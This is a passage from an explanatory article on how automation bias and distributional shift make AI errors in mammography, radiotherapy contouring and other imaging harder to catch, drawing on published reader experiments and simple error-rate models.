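# Automation bias and distributional shift as clinical risks of AI in radiology and radiotherapy

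## How AI outputs enter imaging and radiotherapy decisions

Radiology uses images of the body, such as X-rays, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), to diagnose disease. Radiotherapy treats disease, mostly cancer, with radiation, and also begins with a scan. In both fields, artificial intelligence (AI) software now does some of the work that staff used to do themselves, such as marking a suspicious spot on a mammogram or outlining the heart on a CT scan. A member of staff then accepts, corrects or discards the output.

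This arrangement carries two risks. Staff may rely on the output when they should doubt it, which is automation bias. The software may also perform worse in a particular hospital than it did in testing because the scanners, patients or protocols there differ from those in the data used to develop it, a difference called distributional shift. How much harm either can do depends on where in the pathway the output appears and who looks at it next.

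### A mammogram

In routine breast screening, a radiographer (in the United States, a technologist) takes X-rays of each breast, normally from two angles. Software can analyse the images before anyone opens them. Some products mark a mass or a cluster of calcium specks. Many add a score that rises with the suspicion of cancer, and some suggest a category on the scale that radiologists use in their reports.

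A less visible use of AI is sorting examinations. The software moves those with high scores to the top of the reading list or, in some screening programmes, sends those with low scores to one reader instead of two. A radiologist who opens an examination from the low-score list already knows that the software rated it low, even if the image has no marks.

Whoever reads a screening mammogram must decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. In the United States, one radiologist usually makes this decision. The British programme and many other European ones use two readers, who may include specially trained radiographers, and a third reader or a consensus meeting settles disagreements. If the woman is recalled, the assessment clinic checks the decision by taking more images and, if doubt remains, a biopsy. If she is wrongly given the all-clear, there is no further check until her next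 invitation, which in Britain comes three years later, unless she finds a lump first.

The medical physics expert, the formally recognised physicist who advises on dose, equipment and quality assurance, is often the person who knows that the clinic has replaced a detector or updated its image processing, but does not read the mammograms. Either change can alter the images the software receives. AI may also have altered the image itself. Eadicicco's *This job has become the ultimate case study*, a CNN report of February 2026, describes radiologists using AI to improve image quality, prioritise scans and help summarise reports.

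### A course of radiotherapy

The second patient has lung cancer. A therapeutic radiographer takes a planning CT with him in the position he will be treated in. Staff then usually outline the relevant structures on the scan, and afterwards position and adjust the beams to suit those outlines (Baroudi, Brock and colleagues, 2023, *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*).

Some of the outlines are target volumes, the regions that the beams must treat. The oncologist starts from the visible tumour (the gross tumour volume), adds a border for spread too small to see (the clinical target volume), then a margin for movement and imperfect positioning (the planning target volume). The others are organs at risk, healthy organs near the target whose dose staff must limit. For this patient they include the lungs, heart, oesophagus and spinal cord. Each has dose constraints, such as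 limits on the dose to any part of the spinal cord, the mean dose to the heart, or the share of the lungs that receives more than 20 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed dose). Planning software then searches for beam angles, shapes and intensities that give the target its prescribed dose within those constraints.

AI can do both the outlining and the planning. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) describes two types of auto-contouring, the automatic outlining of organs or target volumes. Older, atlas-based systems warp the outlines of 20 or more earlier patients to fit the new scan. Newer, deep-learning systems assign every voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel, to a structure, using patterns from a large set of labelled scans. In 2024 the College, the British professional body for radiologists and clinical oncologists, wrote that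 commercial systems did not yet outline the gross tumour volume. That has begun to change. The US Food and Drug Administration's public list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, has a June 2025 entry for a Brainlab radiotherapy package with a component named "AI Tumor Segmentation". For planning, Baroudi and colleagues distinguish knowledge-based tools, which predict a dose distribution from the plans of earlier patients, from tools that follow programmed rules to imitate a human planner.

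Several people share the checking. Many departments have a dosimetrist, a specialist in treatment planning, correct the organ outlines to free the oncologist's time. The oncologist reviews the target volumes and normally approves the outlines, and whoever approves the outlines is responsible for them. A physicist checks the finished plan, and colleagues may then peer-review the case. The medical physics expert contributes mainly at an earlier stage, during commissioning, when the department tests a system locally before clinical use and decides what it may be used for.

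### How an outline error becomes a dose error

Planning software relies on contours to locate the anatomy. Suppose the auto-contour of the oesophagus stops 2 cm short and nobody extends it. No dose constraint then applies to the missing stretch, and the plan may give that tissue 2 Gy a session when a correct contour would have limited it to 1.2 Gy. Over 30 sessions, these illustrative doses add up to 60 Gy instead of 36 Gy.

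The usual check on the plan can miss this. Staff judge a plan largely from its dose-volume histogram, a graph of how much of each organ receives how much dose. The planning system calculates that graph from the same outline, so the graph leaves out the missing 2 cm too. If the outline is instead too large, the planner may hold dose back from the tumour to protect tissue that is not part of the organ.

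An error in the outline becomes more serious because it is repeated at every session. It does not partly cancel out, as the errors do when a patient lies a few millimetres out of position in a different way each day. Radiotherapy staff call this a systematic error, and the Royal College of Radiologists counts contouring among its biggest potential sources. Hand-drawn outlines carry the same risk. Online adaptive radiotherapy is a partial exception because staff adjust the outlines at each session, but they have little time to check them while the patient lies on the couch.

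Many outline errors have no clinical effect. An error of a few millimetres matters little where the dose changes gradually, but it can matter a lot where the dose falls steeply beside the target or where the patient gets a very high dose in a few sessions. The review by Baroudi and colleagues cites nine studies that compared doses from automatic and manual outlines, and seven found no difference or a very small one. In one of the other two, researchers used deep learning to re-outline hearts from a lung cancer trial and found mean heart doses 3 Gy higher than those from the manual outlines. The manual outlines may well have been the faulty ones, since the review also reports that doses from automatic heart outlines correlated better with survival.

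Such averages provide little information about rare failures. One of the reassuring studies covered 20 lung treatment plans, and a failure that affects one patient in 200 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of that size.

### Terms for what goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. For example, an oncologist might notice that the outlined heart looks small, reason that the software is usually right, and approve the outline. The Royal College of Radiologists uses a definition in which reviewers "eventually" favour the system, which suggests a habit that grows with use.

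Clinicians who rely on AI can make two kinds of error. In a commission error, they act on a wrong output, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless lymph node. In an omission error, they fail to act because the AI gave no prompt, as when a radiologist misses a faint distortion that the software left unmarked.

Anchoring bias is the undue influence of the first interpretation a person sees. A colleague's outline could have the same effect as a machine's, since the bias does not require trust in machines. A dosimetrist correcting an outline of a salivary gland might move its edge by 1 mm, even though they would have put it 5 mm away if they had drawn it from scratch. Auto-contours make this bias more likely because they tend to have smooth edges and plausible shapes even where they are wrong.

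Deskilling means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the task. A trainee who has only edited auto-contours may be unable to outline a patient with altered anatomy after bowel surgery, and the software is likely to fail on such patients.

Distributional shift is a difference between the data that developers used to train or test an AI system and the data it processes in use. An obvious example is using a model built from adult scans on a child. Metal hips, a different scanning position or the absence of contrast dye can have the same effect. Performance drift is a change in the system's measured performance over time. For example, after a software upgrade changes how a CT scanner reconstructs images, the system's bowel outlines might need a good deal of editing in autumn when they needed little in spring. Shift often causes drift, but either can occur without the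 other. A model may perform well on unfamiliar scans, and the Royal College of Radiologists notes that a change in the underlying hardware or software library can alter a model's results with no change in the patients.

### Measures of accuracy

For software that detects disease, sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. When a radiologist sees a mark, the relevant measure is positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who do not have it.

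Predictive values depend on how common the disease is. The table shows the results that hypothetical software with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would give for 10,000 women in each of two settings.

| | Screening (60 cancers) | Clinic for women with symptoms (1,000 cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer flagged | 54 | 900 |
| Women without cancer flagged | 497 | 450 |
| Positive predictive value | 9.8% | 66.7% |
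| Negative predictive value | 99.9% | 98.8% |

One flag in ten is correct in screening, compared with two in three in the clinic. A department that judges flags in one setting by its experience in the other will misjudge how likely they are to be correct, even if the software performs as before.

Outlines need other measures, such as Dice overlap, which compares two outlines, usually the software's and a reference drawn by an expert. Dice is twice the volume they share, divided by the sum of their volumes, so it runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (perfect agreement). Two outlines of 100 cm³ that share 90 cm³ have a Dice of 0.9. A high Dice can hide local errors in large organs. The outline of a 2,000 cm³ lung could miss 20 cm³ right beside the tumour and still have a Dice of 0.995.

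Surface Dice instead measures the share of the two outlines' surfaces that agree within a set tolerance, such as 2 mm, and 1 again means full agreement. A score means little without its tolerance, because a looser tolerance raises it. Baroudi and colleagues summarise a comparison of 13 measures on 49 scans of the female pelvis, in which surface Dice with a tolerance of 1 to 3 mm was the best guide to whether an outline was clinically acceptable. However, it still averages over the whole organ and needs a reference outline, which is itself the judgement of one person or panel. The profession has no agreed pass mark for either measure, so the Royal College of Radiologists asks departments to examine doses and look at the outlines as well.

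### How far AI has spread

The best counts are of authorised devices. In February 2026, Eadicicco reported that 1,041 of the 1,357 AI-enabled devices with FDA authorisation, or 77%, were for radiology. By September 2026, Mesko had counted 1,230 radiology devices out of 1,614, or 76%, in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, reported that radiology's share of new authorisations fell from 85.5% in 2020–2022 to 77.5% in 2023–2025.

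The FDA's radiology category is broad, covering auto-contouring and treatment-planning products as well as MRI scanners and ultrasound machines with built-in AI. The agency warns that its list of AI-enabled devices is not comprehensive. Of the 1,094 radiology devices authorised by the end of 2025, Lee and Youn could identify the imaging type for 629. Only 44 of those were for mammography and 34 for radiotherapy planning.

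Authorisation is also weak evidence that a device benefits patients. About 96% of the devices were authorised through a route that requires the maker to show substantial equivalence to a product already on the market. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 devices to registered prospective trials and found studies of outcomes such as death or readmission for only three.

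Authorisation also does not show how many departments use a product. In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) approved nine suppliers of auto-contouring in September 2023, on condition that a healthcare professional reviews the outlines before clinical use. Mackay, Banfill and Bernstein (2026), in *Royal College of Radiologists Guidance Statements on the Use of Auto-contouring*, describe such systems as "rapidly becoming more widely used", a description that does not quantify their use. The accuracy of AI in practice depends partly on the staff who use it. Po-Hao Chen, a radiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, told Eadicicco that much of an algorithm's performance comes from the expert who reviews its output, and he worried that hospitals might be tempted to give that role to someone less specialised.

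## How AI errors and human checking combine

The number of AI errors that reach patients depends on how often the software is wrong and how often staff notice. Distributional shift can make the software wrong more often, and automation bias makes staff less likely to notice. Psychologists began studying the reasons for this bias in simulated cockpits.

### Why checking weakens

Mosier and colleagues introduced the term automation bias in 1998, after an experiment with pilots in a flight simulator. *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes a follow-up in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a similar monitoring task. The researchers told the students that the automated tool could fail but that every other instrument was completely reliable. When the tool worked, students who had it gave more correct responses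 than those who didn't. When it was only mostly reliable, they made more errors, and many followed it even when the other instruments contradicted it.

These students knew that the tool could fail and had the means to check it. The leading explanation for why such people still fail to check is limited attention. In their 1997 review *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley used the word "misuse" for overreliance that leads to poor monitoring or biased decisions. They named workload, the automation's reliability and consistency, and how clearly the automation displays its state as influences on monitoring. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey combined automation bias and complacency, which researchers had usually treated separately, into one model. Complacency roughly means too little monitoring of a machine that seems to work. In their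 account, it arises when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention.

A dosimetrist may have six scans to prepare before lunch. Checking the software's kidney outline properly means scrolling through every slice in three planes, and for months these checks have found almost no errors. The target volume still needs work that no software has done. So the dosimetrist glances at the kidney outline and moves on, and each time no problem appears, a glance seems more reasonable the next time.

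Human monitoring may depend as much on how steady an automated system's reliability is as on how high it is. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer simulation of a human operator that reproduces the decline in monitoring, the influence of variation in the automation's reliability, and the effect of occasionally returning control to the operator.

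However, competition between tasks cannot fully explain automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings of the bias in people who had only one task, and suggest that difficulty verifying the output may contribute. This applies to a radiologist reading a marked mammogram, who may have no second task but has no quick way to prove that a faint mark is harmless.

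Rosbach and colleagues also ran an experiment in pathology, the study of tissue under the microscope. They asked 28 experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but they abandoned a correct first judgement for wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7%. The time limit did not raise that rate, but it made the experts rely more on the AI and made their errors larger when the AI misled them. Some earlier studies found that time pressure increased reliance on automation, while others found that it reduced it.

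Readers can also rely too much on an AI when it flags nothing. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues examined the first failure after a run of correct performance. They associated wrong advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency. A reader may follow the wrong advice (a commission error) or miss a finding the AI did not flag (an omission error).

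### When reliance is reasonable

Alberdi and colleagues object to the word "complacency" because it blames the operator, and they note that researchers do not agree on what it means or how to measure it. They cite Wickens and Dixon, who argued that operators under heavy workload may know a tool is unreliable and still choose to rely on it to save mental effort for other tasks.

In breast screening, computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased them for other readers and cases. The harmful effects could occur even when readers said they mistrusted the software.

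Some of the mechanisms that Alberdi and colleagues propose involve no carelessness. Suppose the software marks nearly every cancer, along with many harmless spots. A reader learns, correctly, that an unmarked mammogram is very probably clear, searches it less thoroughly, and so misses a cancer that the software also missed. The researchers call this "normative reliance", meaning reliance that fits a rational way of deciding.

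A limit on recalls can have a similar effect. If the software's marks lead a reader to recall more women, the reader may have to become stricter about unmarked cases to stay within the assessment clinic's capacity. The reader might then find more cancers in total but miss a few that they would have recalled without the software.

Other errors come from relying too little on the software. When one correct mark appears among several obviously false ones, a reader may dismiss them all and perform worse than they would have without the software. Blind trust cannot explain this kind of error, because the reader rejected a correct mark.

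Skipping checks can look sensible when errors are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of AI-generated outlines contain an important error, and that a full check takes five minutes and catches 80% of these errors. Staff would have to check about 60 outlines, which would take some five hours, for each error they found. If the error rate rose to 6%, finding each error would take under two hours. The AI's earlier record would no longer justify skipping checks, but staff who had cut back on them would be poorly placed to notice.

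Researchers also disagree about how much checking is optimal. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* scored how people divided their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. In that model, the best checking strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently, but they improved over time, which does not fit the idea that complacency was the cause.

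Anchoring raises a similar question about how much influence is too much. Researchers measure it with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A pathologist who first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite work that treats a weight of about 0.5 as rational when the advice is well meant and independent of the first estimate, and other work in which people moved only about 30% of the way toward the advice. In their own experiment, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's first estimate did. They interpret this as moderate anchoring, but it is hard to call it excessive if 0.5 is rational. Even when people give advice a sensible weight on average, wrong advice will pull them away from a correct first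 estimate.

### Three kinds of distributional shift

The first kind is a change in how images look, such as after a detector replacement or a CT software upgrade. The Royal College of Radiologists lists things to compare with the training data, including less obvious ones such as how full the bladder and rectum are and whether staff compress the abdomen. It warns that small differences like these, along with differences in contouring practice, can make the same commercial product perform differently in two centres.

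Predictive values depend on how common a disease is, which can change even when the images look the same. If two clinics use software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a positive result is more likely to be correct in the clinic where the disease is more common.

| | 10% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| With the disease: flagged / not flagged | 90 / 10 | 9 / 1 |
| Without the disease: flagged / not flagged | 90 / 810 | 99 / 891 |
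| Positive predictive value | 50% | 8.3% |
| Disease among unflagged people | 1 in 82 | 1 in 892 |

With sensitivity Se, specificity Sp and disease frequency p, the general formula is:

positive predictive value = Se × p / [Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)]

The software makes 100 errors in each clinic, a rate of 10%, but the first clinic has nine false alarms for every missed case and the second has 99. A reader in the second clinic sees eleven false flags for every true one and may start to dismiss flags altogether. Parasuraman and Riley call such neglect disuse. They blame it mainly on false alarms, which are often numerous because designers ignored how common the condition was when they set the threshold. The same reader also has more reason than a reader in the first clinic to trust an unflagged image. A fall in disease frequency can therefore encourage readers to ignore the software's flags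 while relying on it more to rule out disease.

Sensitivity may change too. Patients with symptoms tend to have larger and more obvious cancers than people being screened, so moving between the two settings usually changes the images as well as the frequency of cancer.

The third kind of shift is a change in what a label means. The guidance on auto-contouring gives examples from radiotherapy. Staff outline the heart alone for conventional treatment of the oesophagus, but the heart and the pulmonary artery for high-precision treatment of the lung. "Spinal cord" means the cord itself, seen on MRI, in high-precision treatment of the spine, but the bony limits of the spinal canal in high-precision treatment elsewhere. One cervical cancer trial used the whole abdominal cavity where another used the loops of bowel. A dose limit derived from one definition does not apply to an outline drawn to another.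 The same problem arises with detection software if its developer counted a radiologist's report as proof of disease and the hospital counts only a biopsy.

Some of these shifts are much easier to notice than others. A metal hip may lead the AI to draw a ragged outline that anyone would question. A change in disease frequency cannot be seen in any single image. A change in how a structure is defined can lead to outlines that are smooth, consistent and wrong in every patient, and a reviewer who does not know the local protocol will see no sign of the error.

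### Counting missed errors

Let e be the share of AI outputs that are wrong and d the share of those errors that staff catch. Among N outputs, N × e are wrong and staff catch N × e × d of them. Subtracting the second number from the first and dividing by N gives the share of all outputs that are wrong and stay wrong:

missed errors = e(1 − d)

The table applies the formula to 1,000 patients, with one output each. The numbers are invented, but tests with planted errors can provide real values for d.

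| | e | d | AI errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 2% | 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| After the shift, same checking | 6% | 80% | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| After the shift, weaker checking | 6% | 50% | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The shift alone adds 8 missed errors. Weaker checking alone, with e still at 2%, would add 6. Together they add 26 rather than 14, because staff also miss more of the 40 extra errors that the shift produced. To keep missed errors at 4 after the shift, staff would have to catch 56 of the 60 errors, or 93%, when they expect few from past experience.

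The two changes need not happen at the same time. If the software performs well for a year, d could fall from 80% to 50% and add only 6 errors per 1,000 patients, too few for most departments to notice. The full effect would appear when a scanner upgrade raised e, and investigators might then blame the upgrade alone.

### Why correction logs mislead

A department may monitor its software by counting how often staff correct it. This count is easy to collect, but it includes only the errors that staff catch, so it reflects the error rate multiplied by the catch rate (e × d). An error rate of 2% with a catch rate of 80% leads to corrections in 1.6% of cases, and so does an error rate of 4% with a catch rate of 40%. But staff miss errors in 4 of every 1,000 patients in the first situation and 24 in the second.

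Logged corrections can fall even as safety gets worse. If the error rate is 3% and checkers catch 40% of errors, missed errors rise to 1.8%, more than four times the original figure. Corrections fall to 1.2%, so a manager could easily conclude that the software had improved.

Rearranging the formulas gives missed errors = corrections × (1 − d) / d. Staff can therefore use the log to estimate missed errors once they have measured d separately, for instance with a planted-error test. They can also estimate e directly by having someone outline a random sample of scans without seeing the auto-contours. Rerunning a test library shows whether the software performs differently on a fixed set of cases, but not whether today's patients still resemble those cases.

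The edit rate in real logs also depends on more than e × d. Some edits reflect personal taste rather than errors. Anchoring leads reviewers to correct some errors only partly, but the log records these as fixed. The Royal College of Radiologists advises that an outline needs editing only if the change would affect the treatment plan, so edits may fall simply because a department treats more patients whose plans don't depend on precise outlines.

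### Where the formula fails

A single value of d implies that all errors are equally easy to see. In 1,000 patients, suppose 10 of the 20 original errors are gross, such as a missing kidney, and staff catch 95% of them. The other 10 are subtle, and staff catch 65%. The average is 80% and, as before, 4 errors get through. If a shift then adds 40 errors, the expected total missed rises to 6 if all the new errors are gross and to 18 if all are subtle. The formula with d fixed at 80% gives 12 in both cases. These numbers are also invented, but they show that a large rise in e can do less harm than a small one if the large rise consists of obvious errors and the small one of subtle errors.

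Subtle errors are a concern with auto-contours because the contours' neat appearance can hide them. The guidance adds that algorithms may make mistakes that people do not, while reviewers are used to human mistakes. It also notes that local testing detects generally poor performance on a structure more easily than rare or local failures.

Human and machine may also fail on the same cases. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) models this problem for a person reading X-ray films with computer help, focusing on the correlation between human and machine failures. Suppose that software misses 10% of cancers and a reader working alone misses 20%. If the failures were independent, they would both miss the same 2% of cancers. But if the software's misses are mostly faint cancers, and the reader misses 60% of the same cancers,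 the share missed by both rises to 6%. An estimate based on how often the reader catches ordinary errors would therefore understate the joint miss rate by a factor of three.

The same caution applies to a second checker, whose review is unlikely to be independent of the first. If a dosimetrist and an oncologist each caught half of the 60 errors independently, 15 would remain. But the oncologist sees the same outline that anchored the dosimetrist and knows that a colleague has approved it, so the number remaining is probably between 15 and the 30 that one checker would leave.

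The catch rate, d, may also depend on the error rate. Staff who see three absurd outlines in a week will probably check the fourth more carefully, so a rise in d could partly offset the extra errors from an obvious shift. Staff would not be alerted in this way to a subtle shift. The formula also omits the errors staff sometimes introduce by changing a correct output into a wrong one.

The formula e(1 − d) counts every missed error equally, although the harm from an outline error depends on the dose around it. A fuller version would weight each type of error by its expected harm and add the results. The total might still not show who bears the harm. Alberdi and colleagues point out that a decision aid might lower the risk for the average patient but raise it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group, and might help most doctors while making some perform worse.

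## Experiments that give image readers wrong AI advice

Experiments let researchers measure what share of AI errors staff catch, which they cannot learn from a department's correction log. The researchers collect images with a confirmed diagnosis, show them to readers alongside AI outputs that include known errors, and count how often the readers go along with those errors. Most of this work concerns breast screening, where it began with the computer-aided detection of the early 2000s.

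### Cancers that older software left unmarked

A British trial of that period tested ImageChecker, a program that marked suspicious areas on a printout of each mammogram. Fifty readers read the same 180 cases with and without the marks, and their sensitivity and specificity did not differ significantly. The software missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers, so the trial could provide little evidence about the effect of such misses.

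Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, assembled a set of 60 cases in which the software often missed cancer. It had left 20 of the 30 cancers unmarked or had marked only the wrong place. The researchers kept other features of the set close to those of the trial, hoping that readers would not notice how much less sensitive the software was on these cases.

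Twenty readers from the trial read the set with the marks and recalled only 52% of the cancers on average. To check whether the cancers were hard to see, the researchers asked 19 other readers to look at the same cases without the software. The second group's average sensitivity was significantly higher, and the gap was widest for the cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. The first group did worse even though they had been told to study the films in the normal way before looking at the marks.

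The researchers added the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers at random. Twelve of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. That imbalance probably does not explain the result, since radiologists should miss fewer cancers than less qualified readers. But the groups may have differed in other ways.

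Nine years later, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the original trial to see whether its null result hid opposite effects on different readers. They scored each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without the software, and each reader's skill as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for someone who cannot tell cancers from normal cases and 1 for someone who never errs.

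The software raised the sensitivity of the 44 less skilled readers on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, or about 32 more cancers recalled in 1,980 readings. It lowered the sensitivity of the six most skilled readers on the 15 hardest cancers by 14.5 points, or about 13 fewer recalled in 90 readings. This severe loss is almost invisible in an average over all readers.

The finding is uncertain because the researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the data, and the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from 3.4 to 25.7 points. People who score best in one round also tend to score lower in the next, with or without software, because part of their first score was luck. Povyakalo and colleagues doubted that this explained the result, since readers' skill scores did not correlate significantly with their unaided sensitivity, but the correlation was close to significant.

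### Wrong suggestions from a simulated AI

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS) scale, with the help of what they presented as an AI system. The AI was fake, so the researchers could decide when it would be wrong. Its convincing interface had a heatmap that readers could turn on and off, as RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) shows.

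The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 mammograms came with a wrong one. The table gives the average share of mammograms each group rated correctly.

| Readers | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI advice was wrong, as it was in 12 cases, inexperienced radiologists got about two right on average. The most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in practice, got between five and six right.

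These falls are larger than the harm done by the wrong advice, because they compare cases with wrong suggestions to cases with correct ones and so include the help that the correct suggestions gave. If a group would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly with no suggestion, the correct suggestions would have added about 20 points and the wrong ones removed about 40. Choosing the exact category is also a stricter test than deciding whether to recall a woman. A radiologist who accepts "benign finding" where the right answer is "negative" has made an error that changes nothing for the woman, whereas accepting "suspicious" would normally lead to a biopsy.

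A 2026 experiment by Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, and his colleagues comes closer to measuring the effect of the advice itself. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers manipulated some of the AI recommendations. When readers saw the AI's answer first, they followed it in 65 of 180 manipulated cases (36.1%). When they gave their own reading first, they switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

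The lowest rate of automation bias in recent experiments is 7%, which Rosbach and colleagues found among pathologists. The pathologists were estimating a percentage, so they could move partway towards bad advice without abandoning a correct answer. Rates this far apart suggest that the task strongly influences how much bias researchers find.

### A current tool that misses cancers and marks healthy tissue

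Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used real errors made by a commercial product from Lunit. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later. The software marked any region that it scored at 10 or more on a suspicion scale of 0 to 100. The University of Nottingham team had chosen the cases so that nearly half involved an AI error. The software had missed 14 cancers and had marked the mammograms of 14 women without cancer. In the other 32 cases, it had correctly marked 26 cancers and left six normal mammograms clear.

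The readers' median sensitivity for the cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, which means the typical reader recalled five or six of these 14 women instead of ten.

The false marks had the opposite effect to the one expected from automation bias. Specificity on those cases rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, so the typical reader correctly cleared five or six of the 14 women instead of three. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces one normal mammogram on which the software placed three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall on that mammogram without AI, and two did with it.

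When the AI marks a harmless spot, an experienced reader can inspect it, dismiss it and move on. A low score may even reassure a reader who was already worried about that spot. If the AI misses a cancer, readers have to find it through their own search, and the absence of a mark gives them a reason to search less.

Eye-tracking cameras recorded the number and length of readers' fixations, the moments when their eyes rested on one place. When the AI missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations a second, compared with 0.47 without AI. When the AI falsely marked a case, fixations lasted 0.54 seconds, compared with 0.56 without AI. The readers' gaze did not change when the AI was right. AuntMinnie attributes the shorter fixations to the missed cancers, but the paper's abstract links them to the false marks. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes a passage from the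 paper that also links them to the false marks, calling the review of those marks "quicker, more superficial".

The gaze data support the idea that readers searched less, but the changes are tiny. Over 30 seconds, the drop on missed cancers comes to about one fixation. This alone seems unlikely to have made the typical reader miss four or five cancers out of 14. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer, hesitated, and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

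Part of the result also has another possible explanation. All ten readers worked without AI in the first round and with it in the second. Sensitivity fell and specificity rose in the second round, which would also have happened if the readers had simply become less willing to recall women. Their gaze did not change on correctly handled cases, which is some evidence against a general change in behaviour, but gaze data show where readers looked, not what they decided.

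Taib and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should set their software to miss fewer cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks, but avoid adding marks. Those aims conflict because the simplest way to reduce misses is to lower the threshold for a mark, which adds marks. Median reading time also rose with the number of marks, from 25 seconds for cases with none to 34 seconds for those with four or more.

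An earlier eye-tracking experiment by Jessie Gommers and colleagues, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), had more favourable results. Twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, with and without another commercial tool. Hall (2025) reports that their sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not change with the tool, but their area under the curve, which measures how well a reader ranks cancers above normal cases, rose by 4%.

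These results average over all the cases, so gains where the AI was right could have outweighed losses where it was wrong. With AI, the radiologists spent more time looking at the areas it flagged and less at the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. This habit could explain both the gains and the losses, since it helps when the flagged area contains the cancer but does harm when the cancer is elsewhere.

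### False marks on brain arteries

False marks are sometimes harder to dismiss. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) studied software that marks possible aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst and bleed into the space around the brain. Nine radiologists read 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries twice, once with the software and once without. Ten of the scans had at least one false mark, on a harmless feature such as a loop in a vessel. The researchers first showed the readers five correct examples to build their trust, and told them to look at the AI's marks before the original images.

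The false marks influenced the three residents most. They had at most a year's experience in neuroradiology. Without AI, they rated the spots it falsely marked as certainly free of an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings, but with the marks they did so in only seven. Their recommendations for a follow-up MRI of these harmless spots rose from nine to 21. The three board-certified radiologists gave the aneurysm-free rating in 18 of 30 readings without AI and 14 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The three neuroradiologists gave it in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

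The residents also gained the most from the software. They found 69% of the real aneurysms on their own and all of them with AI. The scans contained 12 aneurysms, so the three residents together made about 11 more detections with AI, but also 12 more unnecessary MRI recommendations. This trade-off would be much worse in routine practice. At a prevalence of 2%, and with the typical accuracy that Kim and colleagues take from earlier research, only about one in ten flagged patients would have an aneurysm.

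Two of the radiologists said that in practice they would feel obliged to follow up a mark they did not believe, for fear of legal trouble. Doing so would be a commission error even though the software had not misled them, and a test of image reading would not detect it. Many readers also assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software to catch nearly everything, and worried little about what it might miss. Kim and colleagues did not test aneurysms that the software missed, so they could not tell whether this confidence led readers to overlook any.

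### A model that failed on unfamiliar X-rays

In most of these experiments, the researchers picked or invented the AI's errors. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used a model whose errors came from distributional shift. It had performed well on test images from the same collection as its training data, but was right in only 12 of 21 arm and hand X-ray examinations from an Australian hospital. It gave one of its wrong diagnoses with a reported confidence of 99.3%.

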